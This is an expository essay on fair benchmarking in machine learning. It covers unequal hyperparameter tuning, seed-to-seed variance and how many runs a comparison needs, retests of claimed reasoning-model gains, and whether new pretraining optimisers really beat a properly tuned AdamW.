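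Sometimes replacing a slow evaluation with a faster substitute makes tuning practical. In *Parameter Tuning Strategies for Metaheuristic Methods Applied to Discrete Optimization*, Negrin, Roose and Chagoyén (2022) wanted to tune methods for designing concrete buildings, where every evaluation needs slow structural-analysis software. For two small structures, with 21,870 and 98,460 possible designs, they evaluated every design once and stored the results, so later tuning runs could look them up. For larger structures they used mathematical functions with similarly many local optima, which gives a weaker guarantee that the chosen settings will suit real buildings.

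Standard benchmarks prevent researchers from picking the functions on which their method happens to win. They can also solve the tuning problem if the baseline's developers tuned it for the same benchmark. For example, LaTorre and colleagues describe a new method compared with an earlier one that had done well in competitions on the same functions. The earlier method's developers had a strong incentive to choose good settings.

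A standard benchmark helps much less when the baseline was tuned on other problems. Suppose the baseline's settings were the best of 20 configurations on those problems, and configurations' quality on the old and new problems has a correlation of 0.5. The baseline then keeps half of its gain from tuning and trails a freshly tuned copy of itself by 0.93s. The comparisons by Kazikova and colleagues used a standard benchmark with the same evaluations for every method, and still produced three different winners. LaTorre and colleagues also warn in the same paper as their reply that settings tuned by other authors may not suit a new problem. Their reply therefore holds for baselines tuned on the benchmark in question, and a paper that relies on it should show that its baseline was tuned that way.

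### Why equal numbers of trials may not be equal

Giving both methods 20 trials is much fairer than giving one of them none, but it still favours some methods over others, partly because they have fewer hyperparameters. Suppose each hyperparameter works well in half of its range. If a method has only one, half of its possible configurations are good, so 20 random trials will almost certainly find a good one. If a method has five and needs all of them to be right, only one configuration in 32 is good. Twenty random trials then have a 47 per cent chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 95 trials.

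A competition for SAT solvers, the kind of logic-checking program that Hooker used in his experiment on branching rules, had to deal with an extreme version of this. The organisers automatically tuned every entry for each type of problem before ranking them (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015, *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)*). In 2013 the entries had between 2 and 241 parameters, and each tuning program got two days on five processor cores per solver and problem type, enough for 2,880 runs at the five-minute maximum. The tuner could have tried each of the smallest solvers' 110 possible configurations 26 times, whereas the largest solver had about 10^974 configurations.

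More hyperparameters can also give a method an advantage, since they leave more room for improvement. Suppose two methods have the same average quality, but the standard deviation across configurations is s for one and 2s for the other. With one random configuration each, the methods tie on average. With the best of 20 noise-free trials each, the more variable method leads by an average of 1.87s. This comparison is fair, and a user who is prepared to run 20 trials will do better with the more variable method, but the claim that it is better is only true for a tuning budget of about that size.

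Prior knowledge can matter more than the number of trials. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested language models as advisers that propose the next configuration to try, on tasks with tabular data. With equal budgets and several seeds, the adviser seemed to find good settings in fewer trials than conventional search, but this advantage came from starting with a good default configuration. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the score used for tuning and nothing measurable on held-out data. When conventional search started from the same default, it caught up within a few evaluations and then overtook the adviser.

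A variant's inventors usually start the official tuning with an advantage, because they have already run their method many times and know which ranges are worth searching. Twenty trials in a narrow range around good values can do as well as hundreds in a wide one. Those earlier runs were also tuning, even if researchers don't count them in their papers. A baseline's long history can instead give it the advantage, since its published defaults may rest on years of other people's trials.

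Some benchmarks now regulate the search ranges too. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that work with geographic data such as satellite images, allows at most 16 trials per dataset. The ranges should be mostly the same across datasets, and reviewers may flag entries with overly customised ranges as "over-engineered". Participants choose a configuration on validation data, then train it five more times and measure it on the test set. In the model above, the trial limit restricts the unearned lead, while retraining and using a separate test set remove most of the luck from the reported score. Identical ranges can still be unfair if two methods need very different values, as can happen with the learning rates of neural-network optimisers.

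The quality of the tuning can also differ. LaTorre and colleagues list common mistakes in tuning by hand, such as testing only extreme values or adjusting one parameter at a time, which can miss good combinations. If the baseline gets 20 trials of that kind and the variant gets 20 guided by a good tuning program, the baseline has been tuned less well. The SAT challenge avoided this by applying the same tuning procedure to every entry. It used up to three tuning programs per solver, so that the result didn't depend on which solver suited which tuner, and measured the final configuration on problems not used for tuning.

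### Users who will never tune

Comparing every method at its best suits people who will tune a method before using it, but many won't. The main SAT competition runs each solver at its default settings, which rewards solvers that work well without tuning. Hutter and colleagues created their challenge for a different user, who has one application and can leave a computer tuning over a weekend. That user can benefit greatly, though the gain depends on the problem. In earlier work, tuning made one solver 500 times faster on a set of software-checking problems but only 4.5 times faster on a set of hardware ones. Rankings before and after tuning often differed substantially, so the winner of one contest may be the wrong choice for users of the other.

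Negrin and colleagues call a method a "generalist" if it performs well whatever its settings. A comparison after full tuning does not measure this strength. In the results of Crossley and colleagues, evolution strategies beat bacterial foraging at default settings, with an error of 0.085 against 0.118, but lose badly after tuning. Someone without time to tune should therefore choose the evolution strategy. Comparing the methods at their defaults is fair for that purpose as long as neither method's defaults come from the test problems.

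Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues pass on a suggestion to include tuning time in reported running times, since leaving it out can seriously understate the effort. If a variant needs 20 hours of tuning and then saves ten minutes per run, it takes 120 runs to recover the tuning time. A courier firm that plans routes every morning would do so in about four months, but someone with a single network to design never would.

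*Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms*, a 2017 paper, recounts an argument that tuning can both find settings that work well and show how performance depends on the settings. To show this dependence, researchers can plot each method's best result against the number of configurations tried, starting with one untuned default. Readers who will never tune can use the first point, and readers who have time to tune can look further along the curve. If the two methods' curves cross, which method is better depends on how many configurations are tried.

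## How much do results vary between runs, and how many runs are needed?

Even with equal tuning, run-to-run variance can make one method look better than another. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial, error and reward, have had particular trouble with this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical hyperparameters and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. Every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as Colas and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How Many Random Seeds?*

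The number of runs needed depends on what makes the results vary, how much they vary, and how small a difference the researchers want to detect.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training or search seed | initial weights, data order, first candidates | more independent runs |
| Test items | which questions or maps happen to be in the test | more test items |
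| Sampled answers | the words or actions a finished model picks at random | more attempts per item |
| Provider or hardware | replies to identical requests, rounding in the arithmetic | repeats of the whole experiment |

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the first three separately. In the task, XLand-MiniGrid, an agent sees part of a small grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One agent was an LSTM, which can carry information from one step to the next, and the other an MLP, a simpler network with no memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained each with 30 seeds, tested all the trained agents on the same 64 maps, and then replayed each one three more times on every map.

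The variance is the square of the standard deviation. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r plays per map, the variance of an agent's average score is

V(seed)/n_s + V(seed×map)/(n_s·n_m) + V(play)/(n_s·n_m·n_r) + V(map)/n_m.

The first term is the real difference between agents trained with different seeds. The second arises because some seeds produce agents that do well on particular maps, and the third because the same agent can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. The last term reflects how hard the chosen maps happen to be. It matters for claims about new maps but cancels when two agents play the same maps and the claim is only about those maps.

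More seeds reduce the first three terms and leave the last unchanged. More maps reduce every term except the first, and more plays reduce only the third. For the MLP, Reveron-Fonseca estimated the four variances, in order, as 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Putting these into the formula gives the following standard deviations for the average score, in percentage points:

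| Seeds | Maps | Plays per map | On these maps | On new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 64 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 256 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

For a claim about new maps, using four times as many maps would help more than using ten times as many seeds. Playing each map three times hardly helps.

The best way to reduce variance can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the saved LSTM agents changed this result for 8 of the 30, and randomness in play accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in this measure. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two methods would take 11 seeds per method using the final success rate,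 but 93 using acquisition. Playing each map three times would reduce the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46 for acquisition, but only from 11 to 9 for the final success rate.

### A rule for the number of runs

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation (sd) across runs, and researchers compare their averages over n runs each. The gap between the averages then has a standard deviation of sd × √(2/n). A test at the 5 per cent level calls the gap real if it is more than 1.96 times this size, which happens one time in twenty when the methods are identical. For a real difference to pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power), it must be another 0.84 times this size above it. Solving for n gives

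n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sd / difference)², or about 16 × (sd / difference)² runs per method.

| True difference | Runs per method | Chance that one run of the better method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sd | 64 | 64% |
| 1 sd | 16 | 76% |
| 2 sd | 4 | 92% |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the same calculation to a measured standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. The standard deviation in the formula has to come from independent runs. Variation between checkpoints (saved copies) within one run, or between scores on different prompts, is a different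 quantity and can give a badly wrong number of runs.

With three runs per method, the rule gives 80 per cent power only for differences of about 2.3 standard deviations. Smaller differences sometimes reach significance by luck, but the experiment then tends to overestimate them. A gap between two averages of three runs has to be at least 1.6 standard deviations to count as significant, so if the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, any experiment that detects it will overstate it at least threefold. This is the winner's curse again, because journals and readers tend to select significant results.

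The rule underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, because it assumes the standard deviation is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same runs. When two methods differ by 2 standard deviations, the usual t-test has only about 65 per cent power with four runs per method, and needs six to exceed 80 per cent.

### When some runs fail completely

The rule also assumes that averages behave roughly as they would if the results followed a bell curve. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tanaka and Mahmood trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32 per cent of the resulting distributions were consistent with a bell curve. Others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, with scores near zero.

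Someone who made three runs of PPO on that task would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing no failures, or 17 per cent with five runs. If they saw none, they would badly underestimate the standard deviation, and the rule would give too few runs for the next experiment. Ten runs would reduce the chance of seeing no failures to about 3 per cent.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean for experiments with few runs. It averages the middle half of the results, so one extreme run has little influence. But it discards the lowest quarter, so on a single task it could almost hide a fault that ruins one run in four. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Estimating that range requires many more runs than most papers have, and with five or ten runs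 it is simpler to show every result.

### Confidence intervals and the probability of improvement

A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two methods is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true difference in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. It is more useful than a statement that a result is significant, because it shows how large or small the gain could plausibly be. The interval can be very wide when there are few runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, intervals around the mean score on eight tasks extended about 90 per cent of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, they extended about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest.

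A confidence interval for the mean measures uncertainty in the average result, and readers sometimes mistake it for the spread of individual runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, 100 runs will estimate the mean to within about 1 point, but one run in twenty will land about 10 points or more from it. Researchers deciding which method is better on average need the interval, while someone who will train a single model also needs the spread.

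The probability of improvement is more directly relevant to that person. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the variant beats a randomly chosen run of the baseline. Five runs of each give 25 pairs, and the estimate is the share of pairs the variant wins, counting a tie as half a win. The last column of the run-count table gives this probability for results that follow a bell curve.

A follow-up experiment by Reveron-Fonseca shows what counting wins by seed can add to an average. Most of the LSTM's 25-point lead over the MLP in the first experiment apparently came from being able to count steps. The LSTM had led on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, which looked like clear evidence that memory helps, but an MLP of the same size that was given the number of steps taken so far came within 3.3 points of it on new maps. The remaining gap was statistically significant, with an interval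 from 0.9 to 6.0, but the LSTM led on only 12 of 20 seeds. It was probably better on average, but that wouldn't reliably predict which of two single runs would win.

The probability of improvement does not measure the size of each win or loss. A variant that gains one point in 70 per cent of runs and fails completely in the other 30 per cent has a probability of improvement of 0.7 but a much worse average than the baseline. Researchers should report the probability of improvement alongside the difference in means.

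### Pairing

Researchers can sometimes get the same precision from fewer runs by giving both methods the same random choices and analysing the differences. If the paired results have a correlation of r, the required number of pairs is about

16 × (1 − r) × (sd / difference)².

Pairing cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter when r = 0.75, but doesn't reduce it when r = 0. Using the same seed number for both methods doesn't guarantee a correlation. In the first XLand-MiniGrid experiment, scores had a standard deviation across seeds of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. The differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 12, the same as for unrelated runs with those spreads, probably because one seed number produces quite different starting weights in networks of different shapes. Using the same 64 maps for both methods helped much more, because it removed the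 map term from the comparison.

Pairing by test question is particularly useful for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise caused by the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to a given question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems, with one answer per problem, needs a gap of 11 percentage points for significance at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

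That makes it easy to compare two finished models precisely, but it does not remove the noise from training. If each method produced only one model, even a perfect measurement of both would not rule out that the better one had a lucky seed.

### Which gains in language-model reasoning survived?

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether published gains in mathematical reasoning exceeded this sort of noise. They tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed that determines the sampled answers. The three benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). One extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

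The researchers describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The standard deviations in their main results table are smaller, mostly 3 to 7 points on AIME'24 and below 2 on MATH500, but still larger than many claimed improvements. Averaging ten evaluations made AIME'24 scores much steadier, and the researchers recommend at least that many for small benchmarks. Even after averaging, the same model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points between five computer clusters with different hardware.

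Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one standard procedure, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the larger ones. Several of the models came from further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested some of the same models for *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging 32 answers per problem. Here are the percentages of problems solved in the two studies:

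| Model | AIME'24, as published | AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME'24, Tu and colleagues | AIME'25, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME'25, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 24.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 | 30.5 |

Open-RS3 did not beat its starting model by more than noise could explain in either study. STILL-3's lead on AIME'24 was 6 points in one study and 0.3 in the other. DeepScaleR led by 6 to 8 points in all four comparisons, and Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only model in this group with robust, significant gains across benchmarks. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, but their AIME'24 gains did not carry over significantly to the newer AIME'25 problems.

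Training helped more when it started from a base model, one that had not yet been through this sort of reasoning training. A reinforcement-learning method called Oat-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH500 from 64 to 79 per cent, though the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 83 per cent. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models gave large gains that also held on AIME'25, where OpenThinker's score rose from 7 to 26 per cent, far more than the variation between runs.

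Both studies reran the tests without retraining the models. Their results are good evidence that DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but much weaker evidence about whether its training method would produce the same gain with another seed.

### Baselines reported too low

Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores with their own standardised results. Eight of the published scores were higher than the retest scores, by almost 16 points for Open-RS3. The other six were lower. One Nemotron model, for example, had a published score of 79.3 on AMC'23 but scored 85.7 in the retest. If another team used the published score as its baseline, a new model that was no better than the Nemotron model could appear to gain about 6 points.

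Tu and colleagues say a more common way to understate a baseline is to give it fewer attempts. Papers often count a problem as solved if the new model gets it right in any of k attempts, while allowing the old model only one or five. Unequal numbers of attempts can produce a large apparent gain even if nothing has improved. For example, a model that solves a problem 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Tu and colleagues also cite a 2025 critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that incorrect baseline evaluations cast doubt on recent claims for reinforcement learning.

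Tu and colleagues caution that their 14 differences reflect a mix of causes, including prompts, scoring rules and benchmark versions. They accept that reinforcement learning works on problems with checkable answers, and ask for matched numbers of attempts and at least three seeds before anyone relies on a claimed gain. Three seeds are a weak minimum because they reliably reveal only differences larger than two standard deviations.

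### Measuring the noise floor

Researchers can measure how much their results vary by retraining the same configuration with new seeds. The differences between these runs are the noise floor, which a gain claimed from single runs should at least exceed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this after weeks of comparing ways to fine-tune models to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been interpreting, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

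The usual error bar would not have revealed this variation between runs. It covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which was 3.4 points either way with about 1,000 test questions. Most of the low-scoring run's deficit came from a logic test, where it scored 36 per cent while the other two scored 54 and 56. It also failed to give its final answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time, against 3 and 10 per cent for the others. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation, though three runs are too few to establish how often it happens.

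Other properties hardly changed between the three runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Whether an experiment needs more seeds can therefore depend on which property of the model it measures.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Under the rule of 16, detecting a 5-point gain could therefore take between 4 and about 490 runs per method. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 8 points, assuming the results follow a bell curve.

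Some training setups are far more stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code by reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each of three reward rules. At 32 billion parameters, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.5 points. At 7 billion it was about 0.7 to 1.0. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.3 points over three training runs of its method. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents train a small language model, falls in between. Here is what the rule of 16 would require for a 2-point gain at each level of noise:

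| Setup | sd across three seeds, in points | Runs per method for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for Greek reasoning | 4.4 | 78 |
| Models trained by AI agents, most tests | 1 to 3 | 4 to 36 |
| Models trained by AI agents, least stable test | 6.9 | 190 |
| Code, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Code, 32 billion parameters | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 |

The last row is somewhat uncertain, because a standard deviation can't be estimated from one run and three seeds give only a rough estimate. But the results were steady under all three reward rules, so the true noise is unlikely to be ten times larger. Zheng and colleagues' main effects were also large compared with the noise. On hard problems, their strictest reward rule cut the share of programs that ran out of time or memory from 17 to 9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1 point in each case.

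Requiring a hundred seeds everywhere would therefore waste a lot of computing in some settings, while three seeds would be far too few in others. Researchers need to measure run-to-run variance separately in each setting, including for pretraining loss and red-teaming success rates. The amount of computing per run also varies enormously. One XLand-MiniGrid run took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas one of the 32-billion-parameter runs that used reasoning alone took about 44 hours on 256 specialised processors. At that rate, 99 runs of each of two methods would take more than 2 million processor-hours.

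Teams that cannot do enough identical runs can sometimes combine evidence from related ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method at 90 per cent power, more than they could run. One effect on accuracy remained supported, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training, which appeared across 15 separately trained models rather than in a single pair.

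### When the same seed gives a different result

Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't always give the same result. Reveron-Fonseca retrained six agents with their original seeds and got exactly the same weights each time. But when *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of question answering, repeated a run with the same seed, the average score changed by 0.0010, for reasons such as the order in which the computers added numbers. The standard deviation between runs with different training-data seeds was much larger, at 0.0054.

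The effect can be larger when an experiment relies on a model that another company serves. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs to solve 120 visual puzzles, then used an evolutionary search to improve them. The search occasionally prompted the model for further changes. Across eight runs with the same starting programs and search seed, scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86, and results on 23 puzzles differed between runs. The researchers attribute this to differences in Gemini's replies during the search.

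Most of that variation affected a whole run at once. Repeating the search three times within a run and averaging would therefore have reduced the standard deviation only from 1.86 to 1.71. Averaging out the rest requires new runs.

Those eight runs also didn't measure the variation caused by the starting programs. In a version of the search that made no further requests to the model, four repeats from one set of starting programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 puzzles, compared with 2.24 across three fresh sets. An error bar based on the four repeats would have been more than ten times too small. For that version, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave the evolutionary search and the plain sampling baseline the same starting programs and compared them set by set, so that a lucky set would help both.

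## Do claimed speed-ups in language-model pretraining survive equal tuning?

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. A full-size run costs too much to repeat many times. Pretraining accounted for over 95 per cent of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, so an optimiser that reached the same loss with half the tokens would save nearly half the total. Since 2023 researchers have proposed about ten optimisers, most of which they claim are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Most of that gain disappears when researchers tune AdamW properly. A few optimisers still beat it, but researchers disagree about how much faster they are and whether the advantage lasts in large models.

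*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) is the most thorough test. According to Wen and colleagues, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig retested the optimisers of their day in 2021 and found that the best one depended on the problem, and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups. Wen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion for language models, with newer optimisers.

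### Eleven optimisers, one tuning procedure

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals. For every weight w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and a running average v of its square. Each step is then

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w.

η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. The last term pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and the weight decay λ sets the strength of that pull.

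Among AdamW's rivals, NAdamW, Mars and Cautious try to make the update less noisy, Lion and Adam-mini save memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. Muon, Scion, Kron and SOAP treat a layer's gradient as a matrix, whereas AdamW treats it as a list of separate numbers. Muon, for example, repeatedly multiplies matrices to turn the gradient into an update that moves the layer about equally far in every direction.

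Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, following the design of Meta's Llama 2. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model found that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Because developers often train far beyond that ratio, they trained at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times it.

They tuned each optimiser by coordinate descent, which changes one hyperparameter at a time:

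1. Start from a configuration close to the one its inventors published.
2. Pick one hyperparameter, hold the others fixed, and train a model with each value on a grid.
3. Keep the new value if it lowers the final validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Move to the next hyperparameter, and repeat the whole cycle until no change helps.

The researchers did this tuning, which covered eight hyperparameters for AdamW, in six settings: the three smaller models at the basic data ratio, and the smallest model at the other three ratios. Most hyperparameters either hardly mattered or had the same best value in all six settings. In six further settings, the researchers therefore tuned only those whose best value changed with scale, which were four for AdamW and only the learning rate for Muon. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they used values predicted by a formula fitted to the best values from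 all twelve settings.

Coordinate descent can miss good combinations of settings, as LaTorre and colleagues warned. But every optimiser, including the baseline, was tuned by the same procedure and with equal effort.

### From a loss to a speed-up

The losses here are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When the loss is 0.01 nats lower, the model gives the correct next token about 1 per cent more probability on average. It is hard to judge from this whether a new optimiser is worth adopting, so researchers convert the difference in loss into training tokens saved.

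For each model size, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at different token budgets D:

L(D) = α·D^(−B) + β.

They then used the curve to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match the loss a rival optimiser reached. The speed-up is that number divided by the number of tokens the rival used.

With 130 million parameters, AdamW's losses at the four data ratios were 3.529, 3.409, 3.322 and 3.262. Muon reached 3.240 with 21 billion tokens, the largest of the four budgets. Extrapolating a curve through AdamW's four losses gives 3.240 at about 29 billion tokens, so the estimated speed-up is 29/21, or about 1.4. The researchers later trained AdamW on 42 billion tokens and got 3.207, about 0.01 better than the curve predicts. Interpolating between AdamW's measured losses at 21 and 42 billion tokens puts the speed-up closer to 1.3.

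A small change in loss can correspond to a large change in tokens, because AdamW's loss curve flattens as the data grows. In the smallest model, SOAP's lead over AdamW shrank from 0.042 nats at the basic ratio to 0.022 at eight times that ratio, yet its speed-up didn't fall. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about growth in total computing. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−*a*), where C is the computing used, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in computing 1/*a* times as large. Some estimates of *a* for language models are as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent change in computing.

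Modest tuning of the baseline can therefore change the speed-up a great deal. In one example, a 300-million-parameter model trained with AdamW reached a loss of 3.298 with a reasonable starting configuration. A longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak) lowered the loss to 3.282, and also halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Together, the two changes reduced the loss by 0.035 nats, almost as much as Muon's lead of 0.040 over the tuned AdamW in the same setting. That lead amounted to a speed-up of about 1.3. If the researchers had left AdamW at its starting configuration, and its whole loss curve had been 0.035 higher, Muon's speed-up would have been about 1.6.

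These speed-ups are measured in tokens and leave out the extra time that matrix operations take. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that good code can keep this overhead below 10 per cent per step. That would reduce a speed-up of 1.4 only slightly, but it could cancel one of 1.1.

### What became of the twofold claims

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
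| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain below 500 million parameters |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
| Cautious | 2 | below 1.2 on average |
| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million parameters |
| Muon | 1.3 to 2 | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |

The most common fault was setting AdamW's learning rate too low. Several papers that claimed a twofold speed-up, including those on Sophia, Mars and Cautious, used a baseline similar to OpenAI's published GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues showed that tuning only the peak learning rate makes AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of about 100 million parameters.

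The best learning rate found for AdamW in the smallest model was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value. At 300 million parameters, a learning rate of 0.008 gave AdamW a loss of 3.264. Halving the rate to 0.004 raised the loss by only 0.008 nats, while doubling it to 0.016 ruined the run, which ended at 7.76. Because a rate that is too high does so much more damage than one that is too low, a cautious researcher who can't run a sweep will probably choose a value well below the best.

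Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but the code they used did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW unstable at learning rates it can handle when the data is well mixed, so they chose a rate that suited that code but was too low for most others. Ravber and colleagues found similar differences between implementations, but here the flaw was in the data loader, and a list of settings would not have revealed it.

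Muon's claimed speed-up over AdamW has varied with the baseline. In the public contest where Muon first became known, it was about 1.3 times as fast. A later study by the company behind the Kimi models reported that it was twice as fast, using AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 in models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW did best at higher rates, 0.004 at 520 million parameters and 0.002 at 1.2 billion. They also cite a separate measurement by another company, Essential AI, which found Muon 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

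The SOAP paper used a separate hyperparameter sweep for AdamW, which few other papers had done, and its claimed speed-up was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

### Why the same settings can be unfair

Some papers give every optimiser the same learning rate and weight decay. This makes the comparison unfair, because optimisers can need different settings. Lion's best weight decay, for example, is about 0.6, whereas AdamW's is about 0.1.

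The update rule explains most of this difference. Lion moves every weight up or down by exactly the learning rate η at each step, so it needs a smaller η than AdamW. Both optimisers also shrink the weights by a fraction η·λ at each step, where λ is the weight decay. In the smallest model, AdamW did best with η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, which shrinks the weights by 0.0008 per step. Lion at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.6 shrinks them by a fairly similar 0.0012, but with AdamW's λ of 0.1 it would shrink them by only 0.0002.

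Wen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.549 for Lion with a weight decay of 0.6 and 3.562 with AdamW's setting of 0.1. AdamW's loss was 3.529, so Lion does worse with either value, but using AdamW's setting widens the gap from 0.020 to 0.033 nats. Whether Kron beats AdamW depends on its weight decay. It does so with a value of about 0.5, which the researchers call crucial to its success.

When an author gives every optimiser the same settings, those settings usually come from work on one optimiser and will suit that one. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, also suspect that inventors start with an advantage in tuning their own optimiser. They had no optimiser of their own to promote. For each combination of optimiser and model design, they searched a grid of 365 configurations on small models of 50 million parameters, then transferred the best ones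 to models of 2.7 billion. AdamW, Lion and Sophia performed roughly alike. Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion took the fewest hours of computing, and AdamW did best on the benchmark tasks.

### Loss curves that cross

Claims of faster convergence often come with a graph in which the new optimiser's loss falls below AdamW's early on and stays there, but the graph may end before the part of training that matters for the comparison.

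In most pretraining runs, the learning rate rises to a peak, stays high for a while, and then decays almost to zero. A high learning rate makes fast progress but leaves the weights jumping around a good solution. As the rate decays, the weights settle and the loss drops. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) measured this drop across many configurations of AdamW and found that it was generally larger for runs with higher learning rates or smaller batches. Two runs with the same loss before the decay can therefore finish far apart, and a run that is behind can overtake the other.

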